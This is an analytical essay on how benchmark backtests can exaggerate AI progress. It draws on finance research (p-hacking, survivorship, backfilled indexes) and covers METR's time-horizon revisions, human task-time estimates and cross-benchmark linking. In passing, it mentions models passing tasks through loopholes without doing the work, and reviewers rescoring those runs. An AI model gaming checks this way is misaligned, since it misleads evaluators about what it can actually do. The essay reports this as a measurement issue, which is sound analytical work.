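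Contamination is less of a problem in a backtest than in a record of scores collected over years. If the benchmark's questions are new, no model released before it can have trained on them, so old and new models start out equal. This holds only if the builders wrote the questions themselves or kept them private. If they took them from material already online, the newer models may have seen the answers. Once the builders publish the benchmark, models added later may also have an advantage, so progress can appear to speed up just after publication. Testing the models on a new set of similar questions would reveal this, as GSM1k did for GSM8K, but only if the older models are still available.

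## Is this the same problem as p-hacking and overfitted backtests in finance?

Even when every model gets a fair test, there are many reasonable ways to turn the scores into a trend. Psychologists and finance researchers have found that choosing among reasonable analyses after seeing the data tends to exaggerate the result, and this applies to AI benchmarks too. But AI progress is far too large to be a product of luck, and publishing a benchmark has nearly the opposite effect to publishing a trading rule.

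### Choosing an analysis after seeing the data

A result is usually called statistically significant if chance alone would produce one at least as extreme no more than 5% of the time. A researcher who runs one planned test of an effect that doesn't exist therefore has a 5% risk of a false positive. P-hacking means trying several analyses and reporting one that reaches significance, which raises that risk.

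Simmons, Nelson and Simonsohn (2011) demonstrated p-hacking with a real experiment in *False-Positive Psychology*. They had students listen to either the Beatles song "When I'm Sixty-Four" or an instrumental piece, then reported that the Beatles group was nearly a year and a half younger, going by their birth dates (p = 0.040). A song can't change anyone's birth date. Everything in the report was true, but it left out a third group of students, who had heard a children's song, and ten other questions that the students had answered. It also didn't mention that the researchers had checked the result after every ten or so participants, with no plan for when to stop. Without the report's adjustment for the age of each student's father, the difference shrank to 0.9 years and p rose to 0.33.

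Simmons and colleagues then simulated 15,000 experiments with no real effect, and counted how often each kind of flexibility produced a significant result.

| What the researcher is free to choose | False positives |
|---|---|
| Which of two outcomes to report, or their average | 9.5% |
| Whether to add 10 people per group if the first result isn't significant | 7.7% |
| Whether and how to adjust for gender | 11.7% |
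| Whether to drop one of three groups | 12.6% |
| All four | 60.7% |

The last figure is higher than the sum of the other four because a researcher can combine every option for one choice with every option for the others.

Gelman and Loken (2013) argued in *The garden of forking paths* that researchers can have this problem even if they run only one analysis. They imagine a study of whether Democrats and Republicans do better on a math test when the questions are about health care or about the military. If the expected pattern appears only among men, the researcher could explain that men are more ideological, and if it appears only among women, that women might be more sensitive to context. The researcher runs a single test and doesn't feel they have fished for a result. But different data would have led to a different, equally reasonable test, so the risk of a false positive is higher than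 5%.

### The choices in a capability trend

An analyst who draws a trend in AI capability has at least six choices of this kind.

| Choice | Reasonable options | How it can change the trend |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 2019, 2023 or 2024 | A later start gives a faster pace if progress has sped up |
| Models | Frontier models only, or all models | Including every model flattens the line if developers release more small, cheap ones in later years |
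| Metric | Percentage score, logit or time horizon | Percentages can make steady growth look like a leap followed by a plateau |
| Success threshold for time horizons | 50% or 80% of attempts | A stricter threshold shortens every horizon, and changes the pace only if it shortens some models' horizons by a larger factor than others' |
| Shape of the line | Straight or bent | A bent line lets the recent pace differ from the earlier one, and forecasters then extend the recent pace |
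| Tasks that seem flawed | Keep or remove | Removing only tasks that the newest model failed can make the line steeper |

The threshold matters only for time horizons, so these options allow 96 different analyses. Many would give nearly the same answer, but some wouldn't. Changing only the start date shortened the doubling time calculated by Kwa and colleagues at METR from seven months to three.

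Removing flawed tasks can widen the measured gap between old and new models. Suppose that on a test of 100 tasks, an old model solves 20 and the newest model solves 60. The builders review the newest model's 40 failures and remove 10 tasks that turn out to be impossible. The old model failed those tasks too, so its score rises from 20% to 22%, while the newest model's rises from 60% to 67%. The gap grows from 40 points to 44, and on the logit scale it grows from 1.79 to 1.95. It is right to remove impossible tasks, but nobody checked the tasks that the newest model passed, and some of those might have had a loophole that let it pass without doing the work.

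An honest analyst can easily run into Gelman and Loken's problem of forking paths. If the newest model scores well above the trend line, the analyst may wonder whether progress has sped up and fit a bent line. If it scores well below, the analyst may suspect a problem with the scaffold and leave the model out until someone can rerun it. Either decision is sensible, and the analyst makes only one of them, but an analyst who always reacts this way will report too many accelerations and too few slowdowns.

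### Funds that vanish and funds that bring their history

Investors choose funds partly by past returns, so finance researchers have had good reason to study which funds' records are missing. *Survivorship Bias in Performance Studies* (Brown et al., 1992) showed that leaving out failed funds can make past success seem to predict future success when it doesn't.

To see how, suppose 400 fund managers have no skill, so each year their funds are equally likely to beat or trail the market. Half the managers are cautious, and their funds beat or trail it by 2 points. The other half are bold, and theirs beat or trail it by 10. When a fund trails by 10 points, it closes and the database deletes its record. After two years, the database contains all 200 cautious funds and the 50 bold funds that beat the market by 10 points both times. In these records, the best funds of the first year are also the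 best funds of the second, and the average fund beats the market by 2 points a year. If the deleted records are restored, the first year's best funds do no better on average than the others in the second year, and the average fund only matches the market.

The bias in measured persistence depends on when funds close. According to *Survivorship Bias and Attrition Effects in Measures of Performance Persistence*, closing funds after one bad period creates false persistence, but never as much as recent studies of real funds have found. If survival depends on several periods together, early winners appear to do worse later, because a fund that starts badly stays in the database only if it recovers. Benchmarks could be affected in a similar way. If researchers drop a test after several years of flat scores, the slow starters still in use will be those on which scores eventually jumped, and sudden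 leaps will look more typical than they are.

Survivorship had a large effect on reported hedge fund returns. Malkiel and Saha (2004), in *Hedge Funds*, used a database that kept the records of closed funds. Of 604 funds reporting in 1996, only 124 were still in the database in 2004. The surviving funds returned an average of 13.5% a year from 1996 to 2003, compared with 9.7% for all funds. For ordinary mutual funds over the same years, the gap was only 1.2 percentage points.

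Survivorship bias can be larger in longer records. *Mutual Fund Survivorship* (2002) found a bias of 0.07% a year in one-year samples and 1% a year in samples longer than 15 years. Likewise, people have had more time to drop tests from a chart that covers many years of AI progress.

Most funds that disappear did badly, so their absence mostly raises the average in fund data, though Malkiel and Saha note that some successful funds stop reporting because they don't want new investors. Benchmarks disappear both when scores never move and when models master them. We don't know which is more common, so the bias could be in either direction.

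Restoring the old records would not fully solve the problem. Linnainmaa (2010) points out in *Reverse Survivorship Bias* that funds often close after a run of bad luck, so their records make the managers look worse than they were. This lowers the average estimate of managers' skill by about 1% a year. An abandoned benchmark's record may be misleading in the same way if people gave up on it just before models started to improve.

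Hedge fund databases have a second problem, called backfill bias, that is even closer to backtesting. A manager can run a new fund privately and join a database only if the results are good. The database then adds the fund's earlier returns. Malkiel and Saha found that backfilled returns averaged more than 5 percentage points a year higher than returns reported at the time. *The Fix is In* (Jorion and Schwarz, 2017) cites a gap of 7.3 points from the published version of Malkiel and Saha's study.

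The usual fix was to delete the first 12 or 24 months of every fund's record. But Jorion and Schwarz found that 60% of funds had more than 12 months of backfill, and that deleting 12 months reduced the share of backfilled returns by only 18%, and deleting 24 months by 28%. The remaining backfill is probably why small, young funds had seemed to outperform others. Jorion and Schwarz recommend discarding everything from before the fund joined the database.

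If backfilled months make up 40% of a fund's record, a gap of 7.3 points raises its average return by about 2.9 points. At launch, a backtested benchmark's record is entirely backfill. Whether this causes the same bias depends on what the builders knew when they made their choices. Builders who run old models before deciding which tasks to keep, or whether to publish, are in the same position as the fund manager. METR's team wrote its shortest tasks before seeing any model attempt them, which avoids the most direct form of the problem.

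### What happens after launch

If a backtest looks good only because of selection, results should get worse on new data. In 2012, the investment company Vanguard checked this for stock market indexes, which are lists of stocks with rules for how much of each to hold. Companies create many of these indexes for exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which follow an index and trade like a stock. A new index comes with a backtest, which calculates what it would have earned in earlier years.

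Vanguard examined 370 indexes, according to ThinkAdvisor's *ETF Buyers, Beware of Back-Filled Indexes* (2012). Before launch, 87% beat the US stock market, but only 51% did afterwards. On average, the indexes beat the market by 10.3% a year in five years of backtests, then trailed it by 0.9% a year in the five years after launch. Vanguard sells ETFs and so has an interest in how investors see its rivals' products, but an 11-point drop in annual returns relative to the market is hard to explain without selection.

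Vanguard's strategist Joel Dickson called the practice "rearview mirror investing" in Institutional Investor's *Study Finds Many ETF Indexes Misleading*. A designer who knows which stocks did well can find a rule that would have picked them. There is also a commercial reward, since ETFs tracking new indexes with backfilled data attracted more money in their first six months, according to the study as quoted in Financial Planning's *Vanguard Calls Out ETF Index Providers*.

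Unlike index designers, benchmark builders usually want low scores at launch. An index designer is more like someone who looks at the curves for 20 benchmarks and then puts the steepest in a presentation.

McLean and Pontiff (2016), in *Does Academic Research Destroy Stock Return Predictability*, separated selection from the effects of publication. They collected 97 characteristics that academic studies had linked to later stock returns, such as a company's size or how its stock had recently performed. For most of them, they calculated the return from buying the fifth of stocks that should do best and betting against the fifth that should do worst. They did this for three periods:

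1. During the years that the original study covered, the average return was 0.582% a month.
2. After those years but before publication, they estimate that the return was lower by 0.150 percentage points, a drop of 26%. The original researchers couldn't have chosen a predictor for its success in this period, so luck and selection would show up here.
3. After publication, the return was lower than in the first period by 0.337 points, or 58%. McLean and Pontiff attribute the additional drop mainly to investors who read the studies and traded on them, which moved prices until much of the profit was gone.

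The 26% is an upper limit on the effect of selection, because some investors probably learned of the findings before publication. Returns stayed above zero, so most of the average effect was apparently real. Academic journals seem to have been a much better filter than index designers, whose indexes lost their average advantage completely.

The models run on a benchmark come from the same three periods: before the builders chose the tasks, between that choice and publication, and after publication. In finance the middle period lasted 56 months on average, but for a benchmark it may last only a few months and include few new models. That makes it hard to tell whether a change in the trend came from selection or from publication.

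### The best of ten worthless strategies

Selection can produce an impressive result even when there is no real effect. In *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014) calculated how impressive the result can be, using the Sharpe ratio. This ratio is a strategy's average return above that of a risk-free investment, divided by the standard deviation of those returns and expressed per year.

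A worthless strategy has a true Sharpe ratio of zero. With one year of data, the measured ratio will vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 1. If someone tries N independent worthless strategies and keeps the best, its expected ratio is approximately

E[max] ≈ (1 − γ) × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/N) + γ × Z⁻¹(1 − 1/(N × e))

Here γ is about 0.577, e is about 2.718, and Z⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. For N = 10, the two values of Z⁻¹ are 1.28 and 1.79, so the result is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79, or about 1.57. An investor who sees only the best backtest sees an excellent return for the risk, although the strategy's expected future return is zero.

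More data helps, because the best Sharpe ratio expected from worthless strategies is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of years. But even with five years of data, someone who tries 45 worthless strategies should expect the best to have a Sharpe ratio of 1. Testing the winner on held-out data doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone who tries enough strategies will find one that passes that test too. Bailey and colleagues complain that analysts rarely report how many strategies they tried.

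We can apply the formula to capability trends. Suppose ten benchmarks all have a true pace of two doublings a year, and the estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The fastest estimate will be about 2 + 1.57 × 0.2, or 2.3 doublings a year. Someone who reports only that benchmark will give a doubling time of 5.2 months instead of 6. This error is much smaller than mistaking a worthless trading strategy for an excellent one.

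The ten estimates also wouldn't be independent if the same models took all the tests. A model with unusually good training data, or a scaffold that suited it, could do better than expected on several tests at once. If every pair of estimates has a correlation of 0.9, the expected gain from picking the fastest shrinks to √(1 − 0.9), or about 32%, of what it would be with independent estimates. The reported doubling time would then be about 5.7 months. The stock predictors in McLean and Pontiff's study had an average correlation of only 0.033, so a researcher searching through them had almost as many separate chances to get lucky as there were predictors.

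### Where the comparison breaks down

Gelman and Loken write that having many possible analyses would not be a huge problem if real differences were large and noise was low. The overall rise in AI capability fits that description fairly well, and no choice of start date or success threshold would make it disappear. GPT-4, released in March 2023, has a time horizon of about four minutes. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, released less than three years later, was about 12 hours, and even the bottom of its confidence interval, 5.3 hours, is about 80 times GPT-4's figure.

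The pace is less certain. If we take GPT-4's figure as exact, the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 allows a doubling time of 3.5 to 5.5 months. Claims that the pace has changed are less certain still. If an analyst splits a record of evenly spaced models in two to compare the pace in each half, each half has half as many models over half as much time, so the standard error of its slope is about 2.8 times that of the whole record. Comparing two uncertain slopes multiplies the error by another 1.4, to about four times the original. If the standard error of the overall pace is 0.2 doublings a year, the standard error of the change is 0.8. Someone who picked the largest of ten independent estimates of the change would expect to find a speed-up of 1.26 doublings a year even if the true pace was constant. If the estimates had a correlation of 0.9, the expected speed-up would still be 0.4. P-hacking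 is therefore a much more serious worry for claims of acceleration than for the claim that AI is improving.

Another difference is that some benchmarks show fast progress because models really are improving quickly at that kind of work. A lucky trading strategy should lose its advantage as new data come in. But if someone chooses a programming test because programming ability is growing fast, later models may well keep improving on it at the same rate. The trend would then continue after the benchmark's launch but still exaggerate progress in work as a whole. Waiting for new results, as Vanguard did with its indexes, can show whether earlier results were due to luck, but not whether the chosen domain is representative.

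Publication also tends to lower a trading rule's later returns but raise later scores on a benchmark. Once a trading rule is public, other investors use up the opportunity. *Why and how systematic strategies decay* reports that the loss of performance is about 5 percentage points larger for each later year of publication, although either competition between investors or the growing use of data mining could explain this increase. Once a benchmark is public, developers may train their models on similar tasks, and the questions may end up in the training data.

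This extra effort can hide the drop in performance that usually exposes a lucky backtest. In the example of ten benchmarks, the fastest appeared to improve by 2.3 doublings a year when the true pace was 2. If developers didn't change their behavior, later models would improve at the true pace and the chart would gradually bend down. But if publication led developers to work hard enough on that test to add 0.3 doublings a year, the line would continue as before, and the original estimate would seem to have been right.

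## How much did METR's trend change when its tasks changed?

METR's time horizons are the best-documented case of a capability trend that changed because its tasks changed. In January 2026, METR reran some of its models on a larger set of tasks, and the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, even though the models were the same.

### From timed attempts to a trend line

METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt its tasks as quickly as they can. The human time for a task is the geometric mean of how long the successful attempts took, so attempts of two and eight hours give √(2 × 8) = 4 hours. If nobody has completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher or outside expert estimates the time instead. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks rely on such estimates.

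Each model attempts each task several times. METR's reviewers look for runs in which the model may have passed without doing the work, and rescore them if necessary. METR then fits the S-shaped curve introduced earlier to the model's results:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the time a human takes to do the task, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how sharply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR estimates h and β separately for each model, plots h on a logarithmic scale against release date, and fits a straight line through the frontier models. The slope of this line gives the doubling time.

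If every human time were twice as long as it should be, every time horizon would double, but the slope would stay the same because the scale is logarithmic. If only the long tasks had inflated times, only the newer models would get inflated time horizons, and progress would look too fast.

Thomas Kwa and colleagues avoided adversarially filtered questions because these are unusually hard for models relative to people, and the time horizon depends on comparing the two. Their tasks are still not a random sample of software work, since METR mostly makes tasks that models can't do yet but may soon be able to. Kwa acknowledged in a January 2026 note for METR that this leaves room for selection bias.

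### The January 2026 revision

METR started with 170 tasks, removed 15 and added 73, which made 228. It also changed the definition or human completion time of 53 tasks. All the added tasks came from HCAST, METR's own collection of software tasks, and had passed METR's quality checks since the original paper. The removed and changed tasks mostly had confusing descriptions, scoring errors or loopholes that let a model pass without doing the work.

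The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. This made the estimates for the newest models more precise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the upper end of the confidence interval fell from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. However, METR had timed people on only 5 of the 31 long tasks.

METR re-estimated 14 of the 33 models for which it had published time horizons. It left out some of the others because companies had withdrawn them, and GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 because they would have needed large changes to the scaffold. It also left out models that had been so far behind the frontier at release that new results would hardly have affected the trend.

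| Model | Time horizon on the original tasks | Time horizon on the revised tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| o3 | 94 minutes | 121 minutes | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 minutes | 101 minutes | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
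| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

On the revised tasks, the estimates for the two oldest models in the table fell and the others rose, which made the trend line steeper. METR described progress since 2023 as 20% more rapid on the revised tasks, but the doubling time fell by 21%, which makes the rate 26% faster (2.8 doublings a year instead of 2.2). For the period since 2024, the doubling time fell from 109 days to 89.

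From the first GPT-4 to GPT-5, the original estimates imply a doubling time of about 188 days, and the revised ones imply about 148. Lowering the estimate for GPT-4 and raising the one for GPT-5 each account for about half of the change.

The revision also changed the measured progress within 2023. On the original tasks, the November version of GPT-4 had a time horizon more than 50% longer than the March version's, but on the revised tasks the two horizons were almost identical.

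METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty, which it calls a natural result of enlarging the set without rigid selection criteria. It also notes that the new doubling time of 131 days lies within the old 95% confidence interval of 129 to 211 days. This is less reassuring than it sounds, because the interval describes how much the result might vary with an entirely new set of tasks, and about two-thirds of the revised set came from the old one. With so much overlap, we would expect a smaller change.

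METR added no new models in January, so the increase in speed between its old and new estimates came from how it measured the models. Some readers still took the revision as news about AI itself. *METR Time Horizons*, a post about the new estimates, reported that models were now improving about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Progress since 2024 had looked faster than the long-run trend even on the old tasks, where the doubling time of 109 days also works out at about tenfold a year.

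### Separating the tasks from the scaffold

When METR changed its tasks, it also replaced its software, moving from Vivaria, which it had developed in 2023, to Inspect, an open-source system from the UK AI Security Institute. This change affects the scaffold, so it might explain part of the steeper trend.

METR ran three models on every combination of old and new tasks and old and new software. The time horizons for two of them, GPT-4o (May 2024) and o3 (April 2025), were as follows.

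| Tasks and software | GPT-4o | o3 | o3 divided by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, Vivaria | 9.2 minutes | 94 minutes | 10 |
| Original tasks, Inspect | 6.0 minutes | 78 minutes | 13 |
| Revised tasks, Vivaria | 6 minutes | 116 minutes | 19 |
| Revised tasks, Inspect | 5 minutes | 119 minutes | 24 |

The last column matters most for the trend because it gives the apparent progress between the two models. Changing the tasks multiplied that progress by 1.8 or 1.9, depending on the software, while changing the software multiplied it by 1.2 or 1.3. On a logarithmic scale, the tasks account for roughly three-quarters of the change. This split is approximate because the GPT-4o figures in the last two rows are rounded to the minute and results vary somewhat between runs. Neither change made much difference for the third model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose four estimates were all between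 56 and 59 minutes.

The result for the first GPT-4 is clearer because METR ran the model on the revised tasks with the old software, shortly before OpenAI withdrew it. The switch to Inspect therefore can't explain any of the 35% drop.

METR also compared the two systems across five models on the original tasks. GPT-4o and o3 did significantly better with Vivaria, but the differences for the other three weren't significant. METR concluded that the new software accounted for relatively little of the revision.

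### Why the trend since 2019 stayed the same

The doubling time for the whole period since 2019 was 196 days both before and after the revision. But METR tested only models from 2023 onward on the revised tasks and reused its old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, so the match doesn't confirm the early part of the trend. The combined estimates fit a straight line slightly less well than the original ones did.

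Fairly large errors can have little effect on a trend measured over many years. At 196 days per doubling, the time horizon doubled about 12.6 times between GPT-2 and Claude Opus 4.5. If a retest had halved GPT-2's time horizon, the count would be 13.6, and the doubling time from the first model to the last would be 182 days, only 7% shorter. An error of the same size would change a trend that starts in 2024 much more.

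Kwa similarly argues that the slope is much the same whether GPT-2's time horizon is half a second or three seconds. This seems to understate the effect slightly. Three seconds is 2.6 doublings longer than half a second, so the choice would change the growth rate between the first and last models by about a fifth. The effect on a line fitted through all the frontier models would be smaller, and Kwa is right that no plausible value for GPT-2 would turn rapid growth into slow growth.

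### Why the newest estimates may be too high

In March 2026, Alexander Barry examined for METR how much its results depend on the choice of analysis. Most of the reasonable alternatives Barry tried lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models and had less effect on older ones. METR's usual analysis may therefore exaggerate the recent growth in time horizons.

One reason is that the longest tasks are probably shorter than their labels suggest. Barry calculates that 80% of individual timed attempts are within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. If many tasks really take four hours, some will be mislabeled as one hour and others as 16 hours. The tasks at the top of the range are there partly because of such errors, which is another case of regression to the mean, this time in measurements of people rather than models.

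To estimate the effect, Barry added more random error to the task times. The time horizons tended to rise as the error grew, so Barry extrapolated back to zero error. This reduced Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 38 minutes, but hardly changed those of models before Claude Opus 4.5. The correction is very uncertain, and Barry can't rule out any reduction between 0% and 60% for frontier models.

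Even a correction of this size changes the trend since 2023 only modestly. Taking the first GPT-4's time horizon as four minutes, the doubling time between it and Opus 4.6 is about 4.6 months if Opus 4.6's horizon is 12 hours, and about 5.1 months if it is 7 hours and 38 minutes.

The estimated time horizon also depends on the shape of the curve METR fits. METR's formula assumes that a capable model will almost never fail a very short task, but real models occasionally do. The fitting procedure accounts for those failures by flattening the whole curve, which can raise the estimated time horizon. Barry demonstrated this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The change only turned failures into passes, but the model's time horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

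METR had also made a mistake that shifted the results in the same direction. Its fitting procedure penalized steep curves, which lengthened the estimated time horizons of strong models and shortened those of weak ones. Correcting the mistake in March 2026 reduced the estimates for recent models by up to 20%.

These problems are worse near the top of the range because so few tasks there can correct a bad fit. Cotra reported that only 19 tasks had estimated human times of more than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. Barry still considers the choice of tasks a larger source of uncertainty than the analysis. The choice of tasks often makes the confidence interval for a time horizon extend by about a factor of two in each direction.

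### Human time is a poor guide between 2 and 30 minutes

METR's formula also assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this using results from 26 models on the 228 revised tasks. They replaced the straight line relating difficulty to the logarithm of human time with a flexible curve of the same shape for every model.

The curve was close to a straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it was nearly flat. Tasks in that range were about equally hard for AI, even though the longest took people 15 times as long as the shortest. Moving from a 3-minute time horizon to a 30-minute one therefore requires much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

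This may help explain why the GPT-4 estimates moved so much in January. If a four-minute task and an eight-minute task are about equally hard, it is difficult to tell from a model's results which is closer to its time horizon. A fairly small change in the tasks can then change the estimate a lot.

Nguyen and Fithian's curves predicted results on held-out tasks better than a straight-line version by all 12 of their measures. The improvement was largest for models with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, and some of the new estimates for these models fell outside METR's original confidence intervals.

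Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each model's ability on an abstract scale, then stretched and shifted that scale to match METR's as closely as possible. The two sets of numbers were almost identical (R² = 0.996), a more reassuring result for people who mainly care about the pace of progress. METR's straight line seems to smooth over the flat stretch, which makes the chart a better record of ability than of the exact number of minutes. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth in METR's chart.

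### Uncertainty about the people

METR's estimates of how long tasks take humans could also distort the trend, since METR ignores failed attempts and often has only a few successful ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried this uncertainty through to the final results, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

The time horizons were less stable than the trend. Taking failed attempts into account raised them by 28% to 47%, because a person giving up after six hours is some evidence that the task takes longer. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move the time horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Errors like these mostly shift the whole trend line up or down, so they have little effect on its slope.

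ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether stronger engineers attempted the harder tasks. If they did, the human times for those tasks would be too short compared with those for the easy tasks. For example, a task that would take most of METR's contractors ten hours might have a human time of five hours because an exceptional engineer attempted it. A model that can just manage such tasks would then get a time horizon one doubling too low, and the chart would understate progress. To check this, METR would need to release data on who attempted which tasks.

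Kwa reports a related worry from a METR colleague, Tom Cunningham. Most of the longer tasks have no timed attempts, so if the estimates are consistently too high or too low, METR may have misjudged how much progress sped up in 2025.

None of these checks uses different tasks. Varying the human times changes the doubling time by less than 10%, but changing the tasks in January shifted it by 21%.

### Later models on the original tasks

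METR chose its first 170 tasks before publishing the original paper in March 2025, so later models' scores couldn't have influenced the choice. It kept testing new models on those tasks until January 2026. The later results are close to a prospective test of the published trend, although METR didn't commit in advance to a list of models to test.

The best model in the original paper was Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with a time horizon of 56 minutes. The table extends two of the paper's trends from that point, a doubling every seven months (based on 2019–2025 models) and a doubling every three months (based on 2024 models alone).

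| Model | Release | If doubling takes seven months | If doubling takes three months | Result on the original tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | April 2025 | 66 minutes | 82 minutes | 94 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 95 minutes | 195 minutes | 138 minutes |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | November 2025 | 134 minutes | about 430 minutes | 173 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 136 minutes | about 445 minutes | 289 minutes |

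All four models beat the seven-month trend, but the last three fell well short of the three-month trend. The last two models came out within a week of each other, yet one implies a doubling time of 165 days since Claude 3.7 Sonnet and the other 115 days. Both are shorter than the doubling time before March 2025, which was about 211 days on the same tasks from the first GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

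ryan_greenblatt (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, published in August 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonably compelling arguments for much faster progress, which might have brought the time horizon to eight hours by then. Instead, the time horizon doubled about every 135 days in 2025, compared with every 185 days in 2024 and every 210 days over the longer record.

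The trend got stronger once new models arrived, which is good evidence that METR's first chart didn't exaggerate how fast models were improving on tasks like these. If the original trend had come from luck in the choice of tasks, it should have weakened, as the stock market indexes in Vanguard's study did.

The results on these 170 tasks are weaker evidence about software work as a whole, because METR prefers tasks that models may soon manage, which favors rapid gains after launch. Developers may also have trained their models on similar work. A real acceleration across all software tasks would produce the same pattern, so we can't tell from these results which explanation is right.

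### Could developers game the chart?

*How to game the METR plot* (Goel, December 2025) had suggested that developers could train for the test. A small number of tasks largely determines a frontier model's time horizon, so a developer could lengthen that horizon by training on similar tasks, perhaps without meaning to influence the chart.

Barry's March analysis included a partial check, which recalculated the time horizons without the roughly 15% of METR's tasks that are public. Most models' horizons rose or fell by 5% to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from just under 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes.

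Nearly all of that drop came from RE-Bench, a small set of machine learning research problems that METR had published in full. Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded every time on one problem that Opus 4.5 had never solved. On three others, the success rate rose from 25–50% to 86–100%. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and simple checks found no sign that the model had memorized them. Opus 4.6 is also especially good at other tasks that, like those in RE-Bench, involve making a program or model perform better.

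Barry's explanation is that a few tasks can strongly affect a time horizon, whether or not anyone trained for them. The check also can't rule out Goel's concern, because a developer can train on tasks that resemble METR's private ones without seeing the private ones.

### From software tasks to other work

In *Against the METR graph*, an essay published in Transformer in January 2026, Nathan Witkin objects to how people use the chart. Witkin describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople sharing it on social media and suggesting that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers.

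METR agrees that the chart doesn't support this. It explains in its FAQ that even a time horizon of eight hours wouldn't mean that AI could do every job. The human times come from people new to the problem, as a freelancer might be, and an employee who knows the project would often be faster. The tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while most jobs involve other people and less definite goals. METR has found that models do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rates drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests.

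Changing the kind of work can alter a time horizon far more than the January revision did. For example, the gap between software and on-screen computer use was 40- to 100-fold. Kwa estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. The same model's time horizon on METR's original software tasks was about two hours.

In some domains, a time horizon means little, because a model that fails on short tasks may succeed on long ones. Nguyen and Fithian note that METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks, and that a 2026 study found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Kwa gives the example of SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance programming jobs. A job's price should be a reasonable guide to the hours it takes, but it didn't predict whether models would succeed, and Kwa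 doesn't know why.

### The November 2026 update

By May 2026, METR's tasks could no longer reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, so METR needed another set. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported results for public models that November. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original set and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially.

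A doubling time from the new tasks isn't directly comparable with METR's January figures. The January revision had already shifted METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 by 34 days, mostly because the tasks changed. A fair comparison would use the same models and start date for both sets of tasks.

The new set is also broader. Newsroom America describes more open-ended tasks that require judgment. In one, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff didn't consider any of the designs useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. A trend based only on checkable tasks would leave out these weaknesses.

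Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that difficulty will keep rising steadily with human time beyond the 30 hours or so that the earlier tasks covered. If two-day and two-week tasks turn out to be about equally hard for AI, a small improvement could raise a model's time horizon from two days to two weeks, and the chart would show a jump of several doublings.

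## Can combining many benchmarks remove the bias?

METR's trend shifted because the whole estimate depended on one set of tasks. Combining many benchmarks by different builders reduces this problem, because the quirks of any one test matter less. But it can't remove a bias that most of the tests share.

### Linking tests through the models they share

The best-known method comes from Ho and colleagues, who combined 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They used the S-shaped curve introduced earlier, giving each model one value for ability and each benchmark one for difficulty and one for steepness. They chose the values that bring the predicted scores closest to the real ones. The calculation doesn't use release dates, so it doesn't assume that ability rises over time.

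The average model had taken only about seven of the 38 tests. The method can still compare models because some of them took both old and new tests. In the example below, Models A and C took different tests, and Model B took both. To keep the arithmetic simple, both tests have a steepness of 1, and the old test has a difficulty of 0.

| Model | Score on the old test | Score on the new test | Estimated ability |
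|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | none | 0 |
| B | 88% | 12% | 2 |
| C | none | 50% | 4 |

A scores 50% on the old test, so its ability equals that test's difficulty, 0. B scores 88% on the old test, which puts its ability two units higher, at 2. B scores 12% on the new test, so that test's difficulty is two units above B's ability, at 4. C scores 50% on the new test, so its ability is also 4.

C's estimate therefore depends entirely on B. Suppose the new test's builders had used B to filter the questions, and B scored 5% instead of 12%. The estimated difficulty would rise to 4.9, C's estimated ability would rise with it, and the chart would show almost a full unit of progress that never happened. If B had instead practiced similar tasks and scored 27%, C's estimated ability would be 3.

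Having more linking models dilutes such errors and helps to estimate steepness. B's 12% fits a test with difficulty 4 and steepness 1, but also one with difficulty 3 and steepness 2. A second linking model's score could show which is right. However, good links between distant periods may be scarce. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which uses a similar method to adjust AI prices for quality, found only ten benchmarks that connected its earlier and later models and could still distinguish between recent ones.

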